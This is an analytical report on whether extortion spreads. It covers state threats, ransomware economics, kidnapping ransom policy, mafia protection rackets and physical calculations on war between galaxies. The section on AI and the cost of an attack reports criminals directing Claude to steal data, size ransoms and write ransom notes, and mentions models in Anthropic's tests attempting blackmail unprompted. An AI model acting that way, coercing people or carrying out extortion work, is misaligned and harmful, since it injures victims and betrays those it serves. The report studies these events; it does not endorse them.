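States are seldom destroyed and don't reproduce, so threat-making can spread among them only if states that make threats grow faster or others copy them. There is little sign that they grow faster. North Korea and South Korea had similar incomes per person around 1970, and the North is now far poorer. Its economic system accounts for much of the gap, but sanctions imposed in response to its threats have added to it.

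States that rely on threats have done better at surviving than at growing. North Korea's government has lasted through famine and isolation. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003 and fell in 2011 to rebels with Western air support, and North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. A state that draws this lesson is copying North Korea's ability to destroy, which can be just as useful to a state that only retaliates as to one that makes threats.

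Even that ability has spread slowly. Nine states have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. During the 1980s it had threatened neighboring states six times to stop them from supporting the African National Congress, and all six threats failed, according to Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. There is no evidence that these failures persuaded it to disarm, but they gave other governments no successful example to imitate.

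A much older case shows that extortion can support a state for a long time. Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli drew part of their income from captured ships, ransoms and tribute for about three centuries. In 1795 the United States promised Algiers $642,500 and annual naval supplies. The strongest European navies could have stopped the practice earlier, but some governments found it convenient that the raiders burdened their weaker competitors. An American squadron forced Algiers to give up its tribute in 1815, a British and Dutch fleet bombarded the city the next year, and France conquered it in 1830.

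That ending depended on conquest being possible. Where defense against conquest is strong, it protects extortionists as well as their victims. Seven weeks of American bombing did not remove the Houthis from Yemen's mountains, and nobody has seriously tried to overthrow the North Korean government since it acquired the bomb. Victims can still respond with sanctions, blockades or destruction of their own, but these may impoverish an extortionist without removing it.

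The clearest hint of imitation comes from Hormuz. In June, after Iran had set up its authority to collect money from ships, President Trump suggested that the United States might impose tolls there itself if the two sides reached no final agreement. In August Iran's military announced that Oman had agreed to share the strait's revenue, according to gCaptain's *Iran, Oman Agree to Share Strait of Hormuz Revenue* (2026). A share of the revenue would give Oman less reason to help shipowners resist the tolls.

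## The record of criminal extortion

States threaten each other too rarely for us to tell whether a tactic spreads when it works. Criminals make far more threats, mostly to strangers, and a gang that earns nothing can disband within months. Ransomware gangs named 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

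Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attacker offers to sell. The term now also covers attacks in which a gang only steals data and threatens to publish it. A gang that breaks into a hospital's computers can lock, destroy or publish its records, but it can't treat the patients or bill their insurers, so it has to make its money from threats.

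### A threat that needs no follow-through

Unlike the raiders, who lose something by burning the field of someone who refuses, a ransomware gang does the harm first and then charges to undo it. If the hospital refuses to pay, the gang can carry out its threat by doing nothing, so it hardly has a commitment problem. The hospital can also check fairly easily whether the gang has kept its promise, by trying the key as soon as it arrives.

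A ransomware gang spends most of its money before the demand, on finding victims and breaking in. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000 in total and each victim who pays gives the gang $400,000. The gang then breaks even if 2.5 percent of victims pay, compared with the 29 percent that the threateners in the evolutionary model needed. The $10,000 is invented, but $400,000 was the median payment in the third quarter of 2026 among clients of Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortionists. Ransomware can therefore stay profitable at a refusal rate that would ruin raiders who had to fight for every payment.

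### How much victims pay, and how many

Ransomware payments peaked in 2023 at a total of at least $1.1 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $892 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026), it expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments, so payments have been roughly flat since 2024.

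American banks report suspected ransom payments to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) gives similar totals, although they include some attempted payments and omit payments that banks failed to notice.

The share of victims who pay has fallen more clearly than the total amount paid. The table shows the payment totals alongside payment rates from Chainalysis and Coveware. The Chainalysis rates are as given in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and Coveware's quarterly rates are mostly from Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026).

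| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total paid, Chainalysis | – | $1.1 billion | $892 million | $820 million so far | – |
| Total reported, FinCEN | – | $1.1 billion | $734 million | – | – |
| Share paying, Chainalysis | 79% | 72% | 64% | 29% | – |
| Share paying, Coveware | – | – | 25–36% | 20–27% | 19–23% |

The sudden drop in Chainalysis's rate probably overstates the change in victims' behavior. Claimed attacks rose by 50 percent in 2025, and some gangs padded their lists with old victims or with victims of other gangs. If the rate is payments divided by claimed attacks, the number of payments fell by only about a third, while the rate fell by more than half.

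The lists also grow when more victims refuse to pay, because gangs mostly use them to punish and pressure those who haven't paid. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the share of Coveware's clients who refused rose from 64 to 81 percent. If gangs listed only refusers, that change would lengthen the lists by 27 percent even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The record number of listed victims is therefore partly a sign that extortion is failing.

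Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a large survey, shows no such decline. It found that 48 percent of victims whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average of the past four years. Coveware's rate is lower partly because many of its cases involve only data theft, and those victims pay less often, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. In the second quarter of 2026, 76 percent of Coveware's cases involved theft, and only 15 percent of theft-only victims paid. Even if all of those cases involved theft alone, at most about 32 percent of the remaining clients paid.

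Advice may explain some of the difference. Coveware recommends planning not to pay, and its clients have expert help restoring their systems. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports an even steeper fall in the share of clients who paid at another response firm, from 50 percent to just under 21 percent in a year, but the number who paid fell only from nine to six. The safest reading is that well-advised victims have become much less likely to pay, while many others still do.

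### Why more victims refuse

In criminal extortion, backups are the closest thing to a defense against destruction. A firm with a clean copy of its files can restore them without the attacker's key, which leaves the attacker little to sell. Gangs responded by stealing data before locking it, and later by stealing it without locking anything, because a backup can't stop them from publishing what they stole.

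The threat to leak stolen files has a weakness that the threat to keep files locked lacked, because a victim can test a decryption key but can't confirm that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. When police seized the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a gang stole records about the customers of Klue, a software company, in June 2026, and someone reportedly paid to have them deleted. A second gang also had samples of the data and made new threats.

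Paying for secrecy is no safer. According to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), someone leaked the internal messages of the Silent Ransom Group, which preys on law firms, in the third quarter of 2026, and the messages identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases quiet. In the bargaining formula, r, the chance that the harm happens anyway, has risen. The threat of publication is also weaker than it used to be, because a firm that has lost customers' data usually has to tell them and the regulator, and may face lawsuits, whether or not it pays.

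Police action has also helped, partly because a few gangs used to collect much of the money. FinCEN identified 267 kinds of ransomware between 2022 and 2024, but two gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit, took about 30 percent of reported payments. Police disrupted ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. In 2024 reported payments fell by a third, while reported incidents fell by only 2 percent. Other causes may have contributed, but the fall in payments followed the disruptions, and FinCEN also links the two.

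LockBit relaunched after the raid but never recovered its position. Pogorelec notes that researchers suggested its former partners had found new gangs to work with and saw no reason to return. The raid also exposed LockBit's broken promises, which gave victims less reason to pay it.

### What gangs do when a tactic stops paying

The gang Cl0p has used the same tactic five times, which makes its record the closest thing to an experiment on the third link of the argument. Each time, it stole data from many organizations that used the same business software, then demanded money from each. The first four rows of the table use estimates from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), and the last column gives their product.

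| Campaign | Organizations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| March 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| Mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| 2024 | Several hundred | None known to Coveware | None known |
| 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest of the five | Unknown |

The third campaign had the most payers even though the payment rate had fallen by about 90 percent since the first. Cl0p made up for the lower rate by reaching many more victims. This approach failed in 2024, when the stolen data was not very sensitive, but in 2025 the data was valuable and victims could not easily tell what was missing. Most victims still refused to negotiate, which Coveware attributes to organizations having learned that thieves' promises have limited value.

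Other gangs copied the tactic after its early success and were disappointed. They imitated what had paid, as the evolutionary models assume, but they did so years late, and Cl0p itself kept going after the returns had collapsed. In February 2026 Coveware expected gangs to return to encryption, where a victim that pays gets something it can verify. By the third quarter theft was still becoming more common in Coveware's own cases, although Sophos found that attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of attacks, up from 50 percent a year earlier.

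Gangs have also looked for victims who will pay more. The amount an extortionist earns per attack is the share of victims who pay multiplied by the average payment, and among Coveware's clients the average payment has risen faster than the share who pay has fallen. In the last quarter of 2025, 20 percent paid an average of $592,000, or about $118,000 for every client attacked. In the second quarter of 2026, the amount per client roughly tripled to $357,000, even though the payment rate hit a record low of 19 percent, because the average payment was $1.88 million. The next quarter, the amount per client was a little over $200,000. A few very large payments, several of them from law firms, account for much of this, and Coveware warns that its cases aren't a representative sample. At GuidePoint, by contrast, the amount per client fell from $120,000 to about $66,000 in a year.

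Some gangs have instead escalated to harassment, contacting a victim's employees and customers or making false emergency calls about its executives. This may frighten some victims into paying, but Coveware now considers the risk of harassment a reason not to open negotiations.

The number of gangs has grown even though their total income has not. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 51 active groups in early 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025. A year later there were 117, of which 42 had never claimed a victim before. Groups drop out almost as fast as they enter. Of the 91 groups active in the second quarter of 2026, 25 claimed no victims in the third. A group called Orova appeared in July, listed 35 victims in August, and listed only two in September.

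This growth doesn't fit a simple rule that threats increase in proportion to what they earn. Part of the growth is only in the number of gang names, since police raids scatter the members of one large gang among several small ones. Entry has also become cheaper, so a gang can survive on less income. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the average price that criminals charge each other for access to a victim's systems fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

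Extortioners in the evolutionary models do badly when they meet one another, and criminal extortioners have begun to target one another. In September 2026 a group called ShinyHunters reportedly broke into Cl0p's website and demanded a public apology and money, with the price rising every 24 hours. Cl0p removed the references to the apology and told visitors that the contact details didn't work.

### AI and the cost of an attack

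Criminals have used AI to do some of the extortion work that once required skilled people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes one criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal also used Claude to read the victims' financial records, work out how much to demand from each, and write the ransom notes. A human directed this extortion, whereas some models in Anthropic's tests tried blackmail unprompted. Another criminal, who apparently couldn't have written ransomware without Claude, sold the ransomware to others for $400 to $1,200.

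Tailoring the demand to each victim could matter as much as saving labor. A gang that demands the same sum from everyone gets nothing from victims who would have paid only a smaller amount, and undercharges those who would have paid more.

A year later, extortion had become more automated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several suspected members of ShinyHunters who used Claude to steal data and threaten to leak it unless they were paid. AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft, which reached the data of about 200 organizations through a single supplier. Another criminal demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one company's data. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns against many victims, which would have required a skilled team a year earlier. It banned the accounts and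 says none of these extortion cases involved its most capable models.

One company caught these cases and chose to publish them, so they can't show how common the practice is. They also don't show how many victims paid. AI makes the threat cheaper to produce, but it doesn't make a thief's promise to delete data any more believable. Coveware's figures show no steady move toward people working alone, who accounted for 13 percent of its cases in the first quarter of 2026, 17 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. But if AI cut the cost of the attack in the earlier example from $10,000 to $1,000, the gang would break even with one payer in 400, so it could stay in business even if almost every victim refused to pay.

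### Why one payment harms the next victim

A victim deciding whether to pay compares the ransom with its own losses, but paying also harms later victims. With the same invented figures, a single payment of $400,000 would finance 40 more attacks at $10,000 each, and if a fifth of those victims paid the same amount, the gang would collect $3.2 million. A payment also shows other criminals that the tactic works. Gangs are also more likely to attack a victim that has paid before.

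Each victim would therefore like the others to refuse, but may still be better off paying. A government can try to solve this problem by forbidding payment, which also gives victims the visible commitment they need in order to refuse. The longest experience with such bans comes from kidnapping.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate was 26 to 57 percent. The study relies on reported incidents, and governments often hide what they pay. Wars and new militant movements can also increase both kidnappings and successful negotiations, which is hard to separate from any effect of the concessions.

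A RAND review by the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), found little evidence that it does. Kidnappers often take whoever is within reach, and some want publicity or revenge more than money. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) likewise found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens militants seized. But it also found that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries and only 25 percent of their American ones.

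The two sets of findings are compatible because ransoms can encourage kidnapping in general even if no country protects its own citizens by refusing to pay. Refusing protects a target only if those making threats can tell who will refuse, and a kidnapper at a roadblock may not know a traveler's nationality, let alone the ransom policy of the traveler's government. Public vows not to pay are also hard to believe. In 2014 the New York Times reported that European governments, some of which denied paying, had provided most of the $125 million or more that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had earned from kidnapping since 2008.

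Bans on private payments have a mixed record. Italy began freezing the assets of kidnapping victims' families in 1991, and kidnapping for ransom became rare there during the decade. But it had been falling since the late 1970s, and police had become better at finding hostages. Colombia made payment a crime in 1993, but its Constitutional Court struck down the main prohibition the same year.

In 2022, North Carolina and Florida banned their public bodies from paying ransomware gangs. In 2024, a gang attacked Florida's health department and published the data when it wasn't paid. A ban therefore doesn't prevent every attack, and gangs that attack any system they can enter may not check whether the victim is allowed to pay. One case can't show whether such attacks have become less common.

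Britain plans to try the same policy on a larger scale. *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release of December 3, announced a ban on payments by schools, councils and hospitals. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure and that the government intends to enact it through a National Security Bill, not yet introduced. Medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours. Ministers dropped an earlier plan to make every victim get a license before paying, so private firms outside critical infrastructure will still be able to pay and tell the government afterwards.

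The ban covers government bodies, which may need it most. In Sophos's survey, 72 percent of local and state government organizations paid ransoms, more than in any other sector. If gangs notice the ban, they have a reason to attack private firms instead, which would gain nothing from it. If they don't notice, a hospital without good backups will lose its records and be unable to buy them back. The policy therefore depends on funding better backups as well as forbidding ransom payments.

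### Extortion that becomes orderly

Ransomware gangs do far more damage than they earn. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated $2.5 billion, about three times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. Forms of extortion that have lasted for generations usually do much less damage relative to what they earn.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that the mafia's main business is selling protection. Where people trusted neither the courts nor each other, a mafioso could guarantee a cattle sale, recover stolen goods or keep a competitor away. Some customers wanted the service, while others paid because they feared the mafioso himself. The two groups can be hard to tell apart, since a protector benefits when the dangers continue.

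A racketeer who expects to collect from the same shop for decades earns more by leaving it solvent. He has this incentive only if he controls the territory, because he has no reason to spare a shop that he expects a rival to rob next month. The payments can still be heavy for small firms. Balletta and Lavezzi, in *The Economics of Extortion*, estimated from records of Sicilian cases that the mafia took about 40 percent of profits from small firms and about 2 percent from large ones.

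Insurers have brought similar order to kidnapping. In *Kidnap* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how a small group of insurers, centered on the Lloyd's market in London, keeps ransoms from rising. They require customers to keep their policies secret, so that kidnappers don't know who can afford more. The family has to raise the money first and claim it back later. Professional negotiators bargain slowly and raise each offer by less than the last, until the kidnappers believe the family has no more money. Nearly all the hostages in such cases come home, which keeps later families willing to pay.

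The system works because the insurers expect to meet the same kidnappers again and share an interest in keeping ransoms low. It is less reliable when a single victim has a great deal to lose. Somali pirates collected an average of about $150,000 a ship in 2005 and more than $5 million in 2010, as shipowners paid more to get valuable vessels back quickly. Armed guards and naval patrols ended that boom by making ships much harder to seize, and hijackings off Somalia fell from 49 in 2010 to almost none in 2013.

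Ransomware has little of this order. No gang controls a territory, several can hold copies of the same data, and many disappear before they can suffer for breaking a promise. Police have made extortion less profitable by breaking up the large gangs, but they have also removed some of the criminals who had the most reason to keep their word. Victims may be right to trust the newcomers less, but the damage continues when they refuse to pay.

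Organized refusal has sometimes worked even against the mafia. In 1991 mafiosi murdered Libero Grassi, a Palermo clothing manufacturer who had publicly refused to pay and had little support from other businesses. Since 2004 a movement called Addiopizzo has signed up more than a thousand businesses that openly refuse to pay and display its sticker. Former mafiosi have told prosecutors that they avoided those shops because asking them for money brought the police. Unlike Grassi, these businesses have allies, who make it risky to punish any one of them.

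An orderly racket is a form of aggression that has lasted by limiting the damage it does. It usually burns fewer shops than a wave of newcomers would, and people who live under it may prefer it to the alternatives. But its income still depends on a willingness to burn shops, so the disposition to threaten survives, and this restrained form has higher fitness than the reckless one. Victims also lose more than they pay. The economist Paolo Pinotti (2015) compared two southern Italian regions, where organized crime took hold in the 1970s, with a weighted combination of similar regions that had escaped it. He estimated that its arrival had lowered their output per person by about 16 percent.

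## Physical calculations about war between distant civilizations

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out how a war between two galaxies would go, and concluded that known physics strongly favors the defender. Wiblin retold the argument in 2026 and drew the hopeful conclusion that violence on that scale won't benefit the attacker and will therefore be rare. The calculations are mostly relevant to the first step of the argument this report examines, that destruction takes few resources even where conquest takes many. Millidge and Wiblin usually treat seizing a galaxy and ruining it as a single category, "attack", but the two face different obstacles.

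The example is a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side uses the energy of every star in its galaxy, which makes it a Kardashev III civilization. Neither side has anything useful left to invent, and nothing travels faster than light. The example is meant to favor the attacker, since most galaxies are farther apart than these two.

### Beams, projectiles and fleets

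The attacker's quickest weapon is a set of enormous lasers powered by stars. They give no warning, because the beam arrives at the same moment it becomes visible. Wiblin puts their combined power at 10³⁵ watts and says they would destroy the Earth in a few microseconds. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the correct figure is about two milliseconds, which is still too short for anyone to notice.

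The size of the mirror matters more. A beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is roughly

r = 1.22 × λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror or array that sends the beam. At a wavelength of one micrometer, a spot 300 kilometers in radius in Andromeda needs an array about 10¹¹ meters wide, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge had suggested thousands of kilometers. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, catches this error but gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters, which at the same wavelength would produce a spot only 30 to 300 meters in radius.

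Even with this correction, the beam could destroy fixed targets. An array 3,000 kilometers wide would spread the beam over a spot about 10 million kilometers in radius, reducing its intensity by a factor of about a billion. At a beam power of 10³⁵ watts, the Earth would still absorb enough energy to break apart in about an hour and a half. A civilization that already surrounds its stars with machinery could also build the larger array.

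A beam can destroy territory but not seize it, and it is hard to aim. The attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets are still easy to hit because they follow predictable paths. Millidge proposes taking the hydrogen out of the stars and distributing it among billions of habitats that change course at random. Attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". If a habitat can change its speed by 1 kilometer per second, after five million years it could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of its expected position, ignoring gravity. A beam of 10³⁵ watts spread over that whole area would be about a thousandth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

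Projectiles can correct their aim on the way. An object of mass m moving at speed v carries a kinetic energy of

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At 0.9 of light speed, one kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy of a 28-megaton bomb. A one-gram fragment carries 28 kilotons, nearly twice the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Such a projectile needs no warhead, and a habitat can't hide from its sensors just by drifting.

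The defender can deflect the projectile instead of stopping it. Space is so empty that a small sideways push will make it miss. The anonymous critique objects that even this push requires a lot of energy, since deflecting a million-ton projectile by 25 meters per second might take 10²⁰ joules. But launching that projectile takes at least 10²⁶ joules, about a million times more, so the critique's own figure supports Millidge. A projectile can split into a swarm near its target, and then the defender's difficulty is finding and hitting every fragment rather than supplying the energy. Still, the energy advantage of deflection is the best evidence in the whole argument that a well-prepared defender can protect its holdings from destruction as well as capture.

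Conquest requires an invasion fleet, which has to slow down when it arrives. A fleet traveling at 0.9 of light speed with a perfect rocket, whose exhaust is pure light, would have to carry 3.4 tons of fuel to stop each ton of ship. With an exhaust speed of a tenth of light speed, it would need about 2.5 million tons. Wiblin's remark that the braking equipment roughly doubles the load is therefore a large underestimate. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between the stars without fuel, but it would glow while braking. Either way, the defender would see the fleet coming for thousands of years, and the fleet's survivors would face an entire galaxy's industry while their own supplies were millions of light-years away.

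Almost any alert defender can therefore resist conquest, but only one that has dispersed and keeps watch can survive an attempt to destroy it. Wiblin acknowledges that humanity, on a single planet with a predictable orbit, is at its most vulnerable now.

### Shorter distances

A defender's warning is the time between seeing the launch and being hit. In years, it equals the distance in light-years multiplied by (c/v − 1), so closer defenders get proportionally less warning.

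| Distance at which the defender could first see the projectile | Warning at 0.9 of light speed | Warning at 0.99 of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| One light-hour | 6.7 minutes | 36 seconds |

Wiblin gives 250,000 years for the first case, which is slightly off. The table's figures hold only if the defender notices the projectile at the stated distance, and a cold, dark object may come much closer before anyone notices it. An attacker with nearly five times the energy can also launch at 0.99 of light speed instead of 0.9, which cuts the warning to a tenth.

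Scattering also protects less at short range. Between neighboring stars, the attacker's aim is only about 8.4 years out of date. If a habitat can change its speed by 1 kilometer per second, an attacker who spread the full output of a Sun-like star over every position the habitat could have reached would hit it with a beam only slightly stronger than sunlight on Earth. If the habitat can manage only 10 meters per second, the same beam could cover every possible position and still melt steel. Defenders who live near their enemies must therefore change speed by much more than distant ones, and keep doing so.

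Millidge accepts that the defender's advantage is small between neighboring stars. His earlier essay, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), was much more pessimistic about war within a single solar system. It called planets a "deathtrap" because any independent spacefaring group could steer an asteroid into one. *Colder Wars* goes further and argues that mutual deterrence will not work in space at all, so pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Extortion would then be rare, because a civilization that sends a demand reveals that it is dangerous, and perhaps where it lives, to a neighbor that may prefer to attack rather than bargain.

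The result for galaxies thus has little bearing on the period before each galaxy has a single owner. A galaxy divided among thousands of factions contains many pairs of neighbors a few light-years apart, and these neighbors are best placed to threaten one another.

### What scattering costs, and what a threat could earn

A scattered civilization gives up some energy, since machinery around a bright star is more efficient than billions of separate reactors. It also thinks more slowly, because signals take longer to cross light-years than to cross a dense cluster of computers around a star. Millidge considers this trade-off permanent, because a beam could arrive before a dense civilization had time to spread out.

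What a target would give up by scattering limits how much an extortionist can collect. In the earlier bargaining example, a target that stands to lose 60 pays 25 to a threatener that would lose 10 by attacking. If scattering cuts the possible damage from 60 to 20, the payment falls by 20, to 5. The target should therefore scatter if it would give up less than 20 by doing so, and otherwise stay put and pay the 25. If scattering required little sacrifice, threats would be nearly worthless, but a civilization that greatly valued fast thought might do better to pay tribute.

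An extortionist also loses surprise, the beam's main advantage. If a civilization in Andromeda makes a demand of one in the Milky Way and waits for the answer before firing, the target has five million years between receiving the demand and being hit, which is ample time to move anything movable. Between the nearest stars the interval is 8.4 years, which may be too short to take a solar system apart.

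The extortionist could instead launch projectiles along with the demand. They would arrive about 280,000 years after the demand, long before any reply could reach the extortionist, so onboard computers would have to check whether the target had complied and steer the projectiles away if it had. A recall signal sent more than 280,000 years after launch could not catch them. The distance would therefore commit the extortionist to the threat in a way that raiders standing in a wheat field are not, though the target would also have 280,000 years to prepare its lasers.

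Wiblin advises a defender to keep a powerful, invisible force that can strike back after a surprise attack. This makes attacking less attractive, but the force's owner could also use it to make demands, and the victim could not disarm the owner first because it wouldn't know where to aim. If both sides have hidden forces and equally exposed holdings, their threats cancel out. If only one side has scattered its holdings, it can do more harm than it would suffer in return, and bargaining theory predicts that the other side will pay it.

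Wiblin comes close to this conclusion when he suggests that an attacker with a concrete goal, such as stopping another civilization from doing something it dislikes, might get what it wants "much more cheaply through some form of negotiation or trade". Unlike trade, which would be harmless, negotiation backed by a hidden arsenal is coercion.

### Weapons that scattering does not stop

A scattered civilization relies on the attacker having to hit each habitat separately. Self-replicating machines get around this because a few can build the rest from local material. A one-ton probe that doubled its mass every year would reach the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, in about 60 years. Wiblin considers such machines ideal for an attacker because they could eventually fire from inside the defender's galaxy, where targeting information is up to date. But he also thinks a defender with sensors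 everywhere could eliminate them if the system kept working almost perfectly under bombardment.

Replicators could be used for conquest as well as destruction, since they could hold what they take. For extortion, they need a reliable off switch. If the machines might fail to stop when ordered, the threatener cannot promise safety to a target that complies, and may be in danger from them too.

Vacuum decay, the drop of empty space into a lower-energy state, leaves the defender nothing to stamp out. *Destroying the universe*, an essay from 2026, compares it to the fizzing of a carbonated drink, in which gas is the more stable state but bubbles take time to form. A bubble of radius R costs energy in proportion to its surface and releases energy in proportion to its volume:

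E(R) = 4πσR² − (4/3)πεR³

where σ is the energy per unit area of the bubble's wall and ε the difference in energy density between the two states of space. A bubble smaller than R = 2σ/ε shrinks and disappears. A larger one keeps growing, and random movement is no help against it, because it sweeps through all the space around it.

The smallest bubble that would keep growing might need only about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one meter. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated this figure for the instability that current measurements suggest. The difficulty is that around 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the field that gives other particles mass, would have to overlap in a region far smaller than a proton. Collisions between a few particles produce this arrangement so rarely that extra collision energy hardly helps.

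The universe has survived cosmic-ray collisions at energies far beyond those of any human accelerator. This common reassurance shows that ordinary collisions are safe, but it is little evidence of what an engineer could do, because nature has never brought a thousand particles together in the required pattern. Strumia estimates that the number of cosmic-ray collisions may exceed the usual figure by up to 60 orders of magnitude, because many occur in the compact objects that produce cosmic rays.

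A 2026 revision of Strumia's paper considers beams of very energetic electrons, polarized in the same direction and converging on one point. In a simplified calculation, a beam strength of 90 made the Higgs field grow and then level off, while a strength of 100 produced a bubble that kept expanding. The beams needed about 20 million electrons, with about as much total energy as five liters of gasoline. But each electron would need millions of times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator yet built. Strumia chose favorable conditions and left out several effects that could change the answer, so it is unclear whether the scheme would work.

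### How likely such a weapon is

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, sent questions to 105 physicists and received 20 replies. The average probability given that our vacuum could decay at all was 45.6 percent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven physicists said 0 to 10 percent, mostly because they distrust the current theory at the high energies involved. Another seven said 70 to 95 percent because they gave that theory more weight. The other six said 50 percent, often as a way of declining to guess.

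The survey then asked how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger vacuum decay, assuming such decay is possible. Eleven physicists said zero. Five said 90 to 100 percent, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything the laws of physics allow. One said 10 percent and another said 50 percent.

Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent, which can't be right if these counts are correct. The five highest answers alone would bring the average of 20 replies to at least 22.5 percent, and the two middle answers raise that minimum to 25.5 percent. Hardly any respondents gave an answer close to 18.8 or 25.5 percent. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum version of the survey, reports an average of 36.3 percent among the very few respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own assessment highly.

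The principle behind the five high answers seems too strong. Physics allows many arrangements of matter that nobody could assemble from any available starting point, for instance because the attempt would produce debris that ruins it. *Destroying the universe* makes this objection in detail. It gives a probability of about 90 percent that our vacuum can decay, but only about 25 percent that anyone could trigger the decay deliberately, even with the resources of a galaxy.

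That figure combines two dangers. The essay gives a 70 percent chance that the Higgs field is unstable and, if it is, a 10 percent chance that engineers could arrange the bosons and a 6 percent chance that they could use tiny black holes instead. Together these make roughly 10 percent. Another 16 percent comes from instabilities in a future theory of quantum gravity, though according to the essay it is hard to say anything about these with confidence. The essay doesn't consider Strumia's electron beams. Even making a single sufficiently energetic Higgs boson, one of the more ordinary steps, might take an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon.

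In the 2025 online discussion of Carlsmith's talk, the guesses were about 80 percent that war in space favors the defender and about 40 percent for vacuum decay. If the 40 percent is the chance that somebody could trigger vacuum decay, and the two questions are independent, the chance that galaxies are hard to conquer but easy to destroy is 32 percent. Using the 25 percent estimate in place of 40 percent gives 20 percent, and multiplying the survey's reported averages gives about 7 percent. All these numbers rest on untested physics, so they justify little more than taking the possibility seriously.

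### Many independent settlements

Jordan Stone, the survey's lead author, argues elsewhere that spreading through the galaxy could make humanity less safe. Settling other stars protects against asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, because no such disaster reaches every settlement. But it increases the risk from dangers that spread by themselves, since any one settlement could start one. Stone's examples include self-replicating machines, vacuum decay and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

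*What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the scale of the problem. With 100 billion settled star systems, a galaxy would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk in every century. If each system has probability p of causing the disaster in a given century, the chance of at least one disaster among N systems over T centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If N is 100 billion and p is one in a trillion, the chance is about 10 percent in the first century and 63 percent after ten centuries.

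The formula assumes that p stays above zero and that the settlements act independently. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, a trillion settlements can't cause it. If a common authority, perhaps a network of AI systems installed before the settlers left, can prevent anyone from building the equipment, the number of independent actors may be close to one. An accelerator longer than the distance to the Moon would also be hard to hide. Stone proposes establishing such an authority before the first interstellar mission, though he recognizes that it would have to be almost all-knowing and that this sounds authoritarian.

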